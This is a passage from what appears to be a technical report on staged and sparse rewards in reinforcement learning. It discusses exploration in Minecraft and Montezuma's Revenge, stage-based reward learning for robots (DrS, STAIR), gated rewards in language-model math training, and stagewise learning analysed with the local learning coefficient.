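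Minecraft's stages are not strictly locked either, since an agent can sometimes take iron from a chest without having made a stone pickaxe. *EviCraft* (2026), which scores language-model agents on 22 milestones, therefore counts a milestone as reached if the agent reaches any later one. In Hafner and colleagues' comparison, an older agent called VPT rarely got past making sticks, but it occasionally obtained iron from chests. When an agent has a low success rate at a late milestone, some of those successes may therefore come from lucky shortcuts.

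### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player explores a pyramid full of traps. It gives points for things like picking up keys and opening doors, but nothing for the long stretches of climbing and jumping in between. The first level has 24 rooms.

Go-Explore, an older method, saves the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. In *TopoExplore* (2026), Go-Explore found the fifth room after about a million frames of play. It found all 24 rooms in 62 percent of 50 runs, and those runs took a median of 42 million frames. The first fifth of the rooms took about 2 percent of that time. With a new bonus for entering surrounded but unvisited areas, the agent found the fifth room after 0.69 million frames, but the advantage had faded by two million.

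The best results without game-specific knowledge come from Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*. Their method, GowU, runs many copies of the game at once and repeats these steps:

1. Each copy plays random actions for a short time, between 3 and 20 steps, and stops early if it earns a reward.
2. Among the copies that are still alive, the method selects the one with the most reward so far. If several are equal, it takes the one in the least familiar situation.
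3. Copies in which the player died restart from the selected situation. Every so often, all the others do too.
4. If the player died in every copy, they all go back to an earlier saved situation.

This method explored about ten times as efficiently as standard methods that train a policy with a bonus for novelty. A second phase trains a policy from the best recorded runs. Training starts near the end of a run and gradually moves the starting point back, much as AdaBack does with worked solutions.

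The search changes only the starting point of each attempt. The actions stay random, and no policy improves. This supports the explanation that fixed sampling fails in staged tasks because every attempt has to get through all the earlier stages again. If an attempt can start at the last stage reached, even random actions may be enough to find the next one.

Choosing by reward could also lead the search into a dead end, like option A in the earlier example. Mhammedi and Cohan assume that progress is possible from every situation where failure is not yet inevitable. The search can escape some dead ends by going back to earlier situations, but it does so only when every copy has failed, so a safe situation with no further rewards would not make it go back.

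Saving and restoring situations is easy in a simulator but usually impossible in the physical world. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes Wayfarer, an agent that learns from one continuous stream of play instead. It has the best results among such agents on a set of ten difficult Atari games, with some of its largest gains in Montezuma's Revenge. Wayfarer learns which parts of a game are hard to travel between and trains skills for moving between them. Its designers observed that it seemed to use these skills mostly at the edge of what it had explored, and to use single actions in familiar areas. Like GowU, it concentrates its exploration at that edge, but it has to travel there each time.

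### Learning a reward within each stage

Robot tasks often divide into stages that a designer can easily name. To open a cabinet door, for instance, a robot has to grip the handle, pull the door open and let it come to rest. Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, use such stages to learn a more detailed reward:

reward = k + ⅓ · tanh(Dₖ(s′))

Here k is the current stage and s′ is the situation after the robot's action. Dₖ is a classifier that learns to distinguish attempts that got past stage k from those that did not. The tanh function keeps the classifier's contribution between −⅓ and ⅓, so any situation in a later stage earns more than any in an earlier one, as in a tiered reward.

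Mu and colleagues learned the reward on one set of objects, then used it to train new robots from scratch on others:

| Task | What the stage tests check | Objects for learning the reward | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Object gripped, object near the goal, everything still | 74 | 1,600 |
| Turn a faucet | Handle moving, handle at the target angle | 10 | 50 |
| Open a cabinet door | Handle gripped, door open enough, door still | 4 | 6 |

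In all three tasks, robots learned better with this reward than with the stage number k alone, which led to only limited success. In the first two tasks, the learned reward worked about as well as one written by hand by experts. Two other methods of learning a reward, VICE-RAQ and ORIL, never produced a successful robot.

The comparison with the stage number is the most informative because both rewards use the same stage tests. It shows that rewarding each completed stage may not be enough when the stages are hard to complete. On the bit ladder, a learner at the right stage guesses the next bit correctly half the time. A robot arm moving randomly next to a door handle rarely grips it, so it also needs guidance within the stage. Nested rewards provide this guidance through the average rewards of unfinished responses.

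Mu and colleagues also reduced the number of stages in the pick-and-place task. The agent learned more slowly with two stages than with three, and failed to learn with one. But removing a stage test also removes information the designer supplied, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing the task. The exact definition of a stage mattered less. Increasing the allowed distance between the object and the goal from 2.5 to 5 or 10 centimetres made little difference.

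The method can also include successful demonstrations of the whole task. These give every classifier positive examples before the robot reaches the later stages, which avoids part of the exploration problem.

### Comparing behavior from different stages

A learner can also get its reward from people who watch two short clips of an agent and choose the better one. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, argue that the choice is uninformative if the clips come from different stages. If one clip shows a robot arm moving towards a window and the other shows it pulling the handle, choosing the second gives the learner little information about how to do either well. When people compared clips of a robot opening a window, they tended to prefer the one from later in the task.

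As a simplified example, suppose a task has 100 stages with five possible actions in each. If we ignore constants, sorting five actions takes about 12 comparisons, so sorting them separately at every stage takes about 1,200. A learner that mixes stages must sort all 500 combinations of stage and action, which takes about 4,500 comparisons. If people always prefer the later stage, only comparisons within a stage are useful, and a random pair comes from the same stage about once in 100 times. This learner then needs about 116,000 comparisons. Luan and colleagues prove worst-case bounds that grow in the same way.

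Their method does not need a designer to define the stages. It estimates how easily the current policy can get from one situation to another and treats situations that are close in this sense as belonging to the same stage. It then selects pairs of clips that are close together and whose outcome the reward model finds hard to predict. On a door-opening task, they compared it with PEBBLE, an earlier method that considers only how uncertain the prediction is:

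| Comparisons | STAIR success rate | PEBBLE success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 93% |

The advantage was largest with a medium number of comparisons, and the results with 500 comparisons varied widely between runs. A program made the comparisons using the clips' true task rewards, so the table does not measure how well the method works with human judgments. In a separate test, people judged the two clips in a pair to be from the same stage more often for STAIR's pairs than for PEBBLE's.

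STAIR also did better than PEBBLE on walking and running tasks that have no obvious stages. Luan and colleagues suggest that STAIR creates an implicit curriculum by introducing new kinds of behavior gradually. This could also explain some of its advantage on the door task. Updating the distance estimates less often made the results worse, which suggests that a division into stages becomes outdated as the policy changes.

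### Making the reward denser during training

In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the reward at a scheduled point in training. At first, the agent earned a reward only at the goal. Later, it also earned a potential-based reward for getting closer. The switch came after about a twelfth, a sixth or a quarter of training. The table gives average performance scores for a simulated robot arm and a maze that resembles a playroom.

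| Reward schedule | Robot arm | Playroom maze |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0 | 17.5 |
| Distance reward throughout | 64.2 | 18.9 |
| Distance reward added after 1/12 | 65.5 | 23.0 |
| Distance reward added after 2/12 | 65.7 | 21.9 |
| Distance reward added after 3/12 | 94.2 | 25.8 |
| Distance reward removed (best of three times) | 0 | 17.6 |

The robot arm scored 0 even at the end of training when only the goal gave a reward, so it can't have learned much from rewards during the first quarter. The delay probably helped by giving it more varied experience, which its learning algorithm stored and reused later.

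The switch in this reward depends on training time, not on what the agent has achieved, so the reward is not staged in this report's sense. The distance reward also gives the agent information about where the goal is. Park and colleagues tried three switching times but only one version of the constant distance reward, so the schedules had more chances to produce the highest score. In a moon-landing game, adding the distance reward after a sixth of training gave a lower average score (63) than having it throughout (140), although the results varied enormously between runs.

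### Gated rewards in language models

In language-model training, a gate makes one part of the reward count only if another part is satisfied. *H²R* (2026) tested this on math problems with the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A correct answer earned 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for a good solution process, while a wrong answer earned nothing. The alternatives gave wrong answers some or all of the credit for the process:

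| Credit for the process | Accuracy | Wrong answers with a high process score |
|---|---|---|
| Only with a correct answer | 45.7% | 0% |
| Reduced for wrong answers | 41.3% | 18.7% |
| Regardless of the answer | 39.1% | 34.2% |

The result is consistent with the idea that credit for the process makes wrong answers an attractive alternative to right ones. But the accuracies correspond to 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the test may have been too small to rule out chance.

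The gate requires a model to solve the problem, which is the harder component, before it can earn anything for its method. On the staged bit ladder, by contrast, easy points lead towards harder ones. The gate therefore protects against misleading rewards but doesn't make correct answers easier to find. *What Broke & Why* warns that if a model almost never answers correctly, a strict gate leaves it with no reward to learn from. It recommends multiplying the rewards for good behavior by a smooth function of correctness instead of switching them on at a threshold.

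A strict gate can also cause problems when quality is a matter of degree. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared two ways of discouraging long responses when training with a learned reward model. One subtracted a length penalty only when the quality score exceeded a threshold. The other multiplied the quality score by a length-based factor, with no threshold. The threshold versions performed worse and produced responses that were too short.

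The first component of a staged reward adds little to learning when the reference policy has already mastered that stage. *STVG-R1* (2026) trained a vision-language model to locate things in videos, with and without a reward for using the right format. The training curves were nearly identical because the model could already produce that format.

### Stepwise learning without a staged reward

In Crafter, achievements became common one after another, but a series of sudden improvements is not always a sign of a staged reward. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, found such improvements in a task with only one reward.

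A mouse moves around an 11-by-11 grid looking for cheese. It earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, discounted more the longer the mouse takes. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 percent of episodes and on a random square in the rest. A network with 15 convolutional layers controlled the mouse and learned with REINFORCE. The grid is small enough to calculate the exact regret at any time.

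Training typically passed through three phases:

1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. It still heads for the top-left corner, but passes through the cheese on the way if it can.
3. It takes a shortest path to the cheese.

Regret stayed almost constant for long periods and fell quickly between phases. At the same time, the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity, rose. Over 25 runs, it averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

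### What the complexity measure means

The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how precisely a network's parameters have to be set. Near a local minimum of the regret, the volume of parameter settings whose regret is at most ε above the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks.

For example, suppose there is a single parameter w. If the regret is w², it stays below 0.0001 only for w between −0.01 and 0.01, and λ is 1/2. If the regret is w⁴, that range widens to between −0.1 and 0.1, and λ is 1/4. The second minimum is simpler according to the theory because w can vary more before the regret exceeds the same threshold. To estimate λ in a real network, Elliott and colleagues add random changes to the parameters near the trained policy and measure how much the regret rises on average.

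The theory concerns an idealized learner that keeps a weight for every possible parameter setting w. After n attempts, the weight is proportional to

φ(w) · exp(−n · Gₙ(w))

where φ(w) is the initial weight and Gₙ(w) is the regret estimated from those attempts. This has the same form as a Gibbs policy, with parameter settings in place of responses. Elliott and colleagues prove that the negative logarithm of the total weight around a local minimum w₀ is approximately

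n · Gₙ(w₀) + λ · log n

The learner favours the region where this number is lowest. With few attempts, a simple policy can win despite its higher regret. As n grows, the first term outweighs the second, and the learner switches to the more complex policy when

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret)

The first two phases differ in λ by about 98. The switch would come after about 8,900 attempts if their regrets differed by 0.1, and after about 114,000 if their regrets differed by 0.01.

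The theorem requires that no attempt can do better than the best policy's expected reward from the same starting point. This is true in the mouse's grid, where actions always have the same effect. For policies that are only locally optimal, like those in the first two phases, the formula needs an extra condition that is not guaranteed to hold. More importantly, no proof connects the idealized learner to gradient descent, so the experiment tests a prediction made by analogy. The measure reflects more than behavior, since it gradually fell during the third phase while the policy hardly changed.

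### How to tell the two causes apart

A rising learning coefficient cannot identify a staged reward, because a policy that handles more stages will often be more complex too. Four other tests would be more useful:

- **Change the mix of situations but keep the reward.** If the cheese is equally likely to be on any square, the corner has no special value, and Elliott and colleagues do not expect the two corner phases to appear. A prerequisite in the reward would still be there.
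- **Check whether the agent has already received the later reward.** An untrained mouse sometimes finds cheese on any part of the grid, so the data contain rewards for the final behavior from the start. In Crafter, the agent's records at 10 million steps contain no iron pickaxes and no diamonds.
- **Train on fixed data that cover every stage.** If the plateaus remain, the network is slow to learn something the data already reveal, as with staircase functions. If they disappear, the missing data were probably the cause.
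- **See whether agents can skip a phase.** When the discounting was weaker and the cheese was on a random square in 60 or 70 percent of episodes, the mouse went straight from the first phase to the third. An agent can't skip a prerequisite that the rules enforce, although it may get through two stages so quickly that the training records show only one jump.

Judged by the second and fourth tests, the early delays in Crafter come at least partly from locked rewards. The long delay in finding diamonds needs another explanation. After 10 billion steps, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 97 percent of episodes, so the last stage was almost always unlocked, but it found a diamond in only 31 percent.
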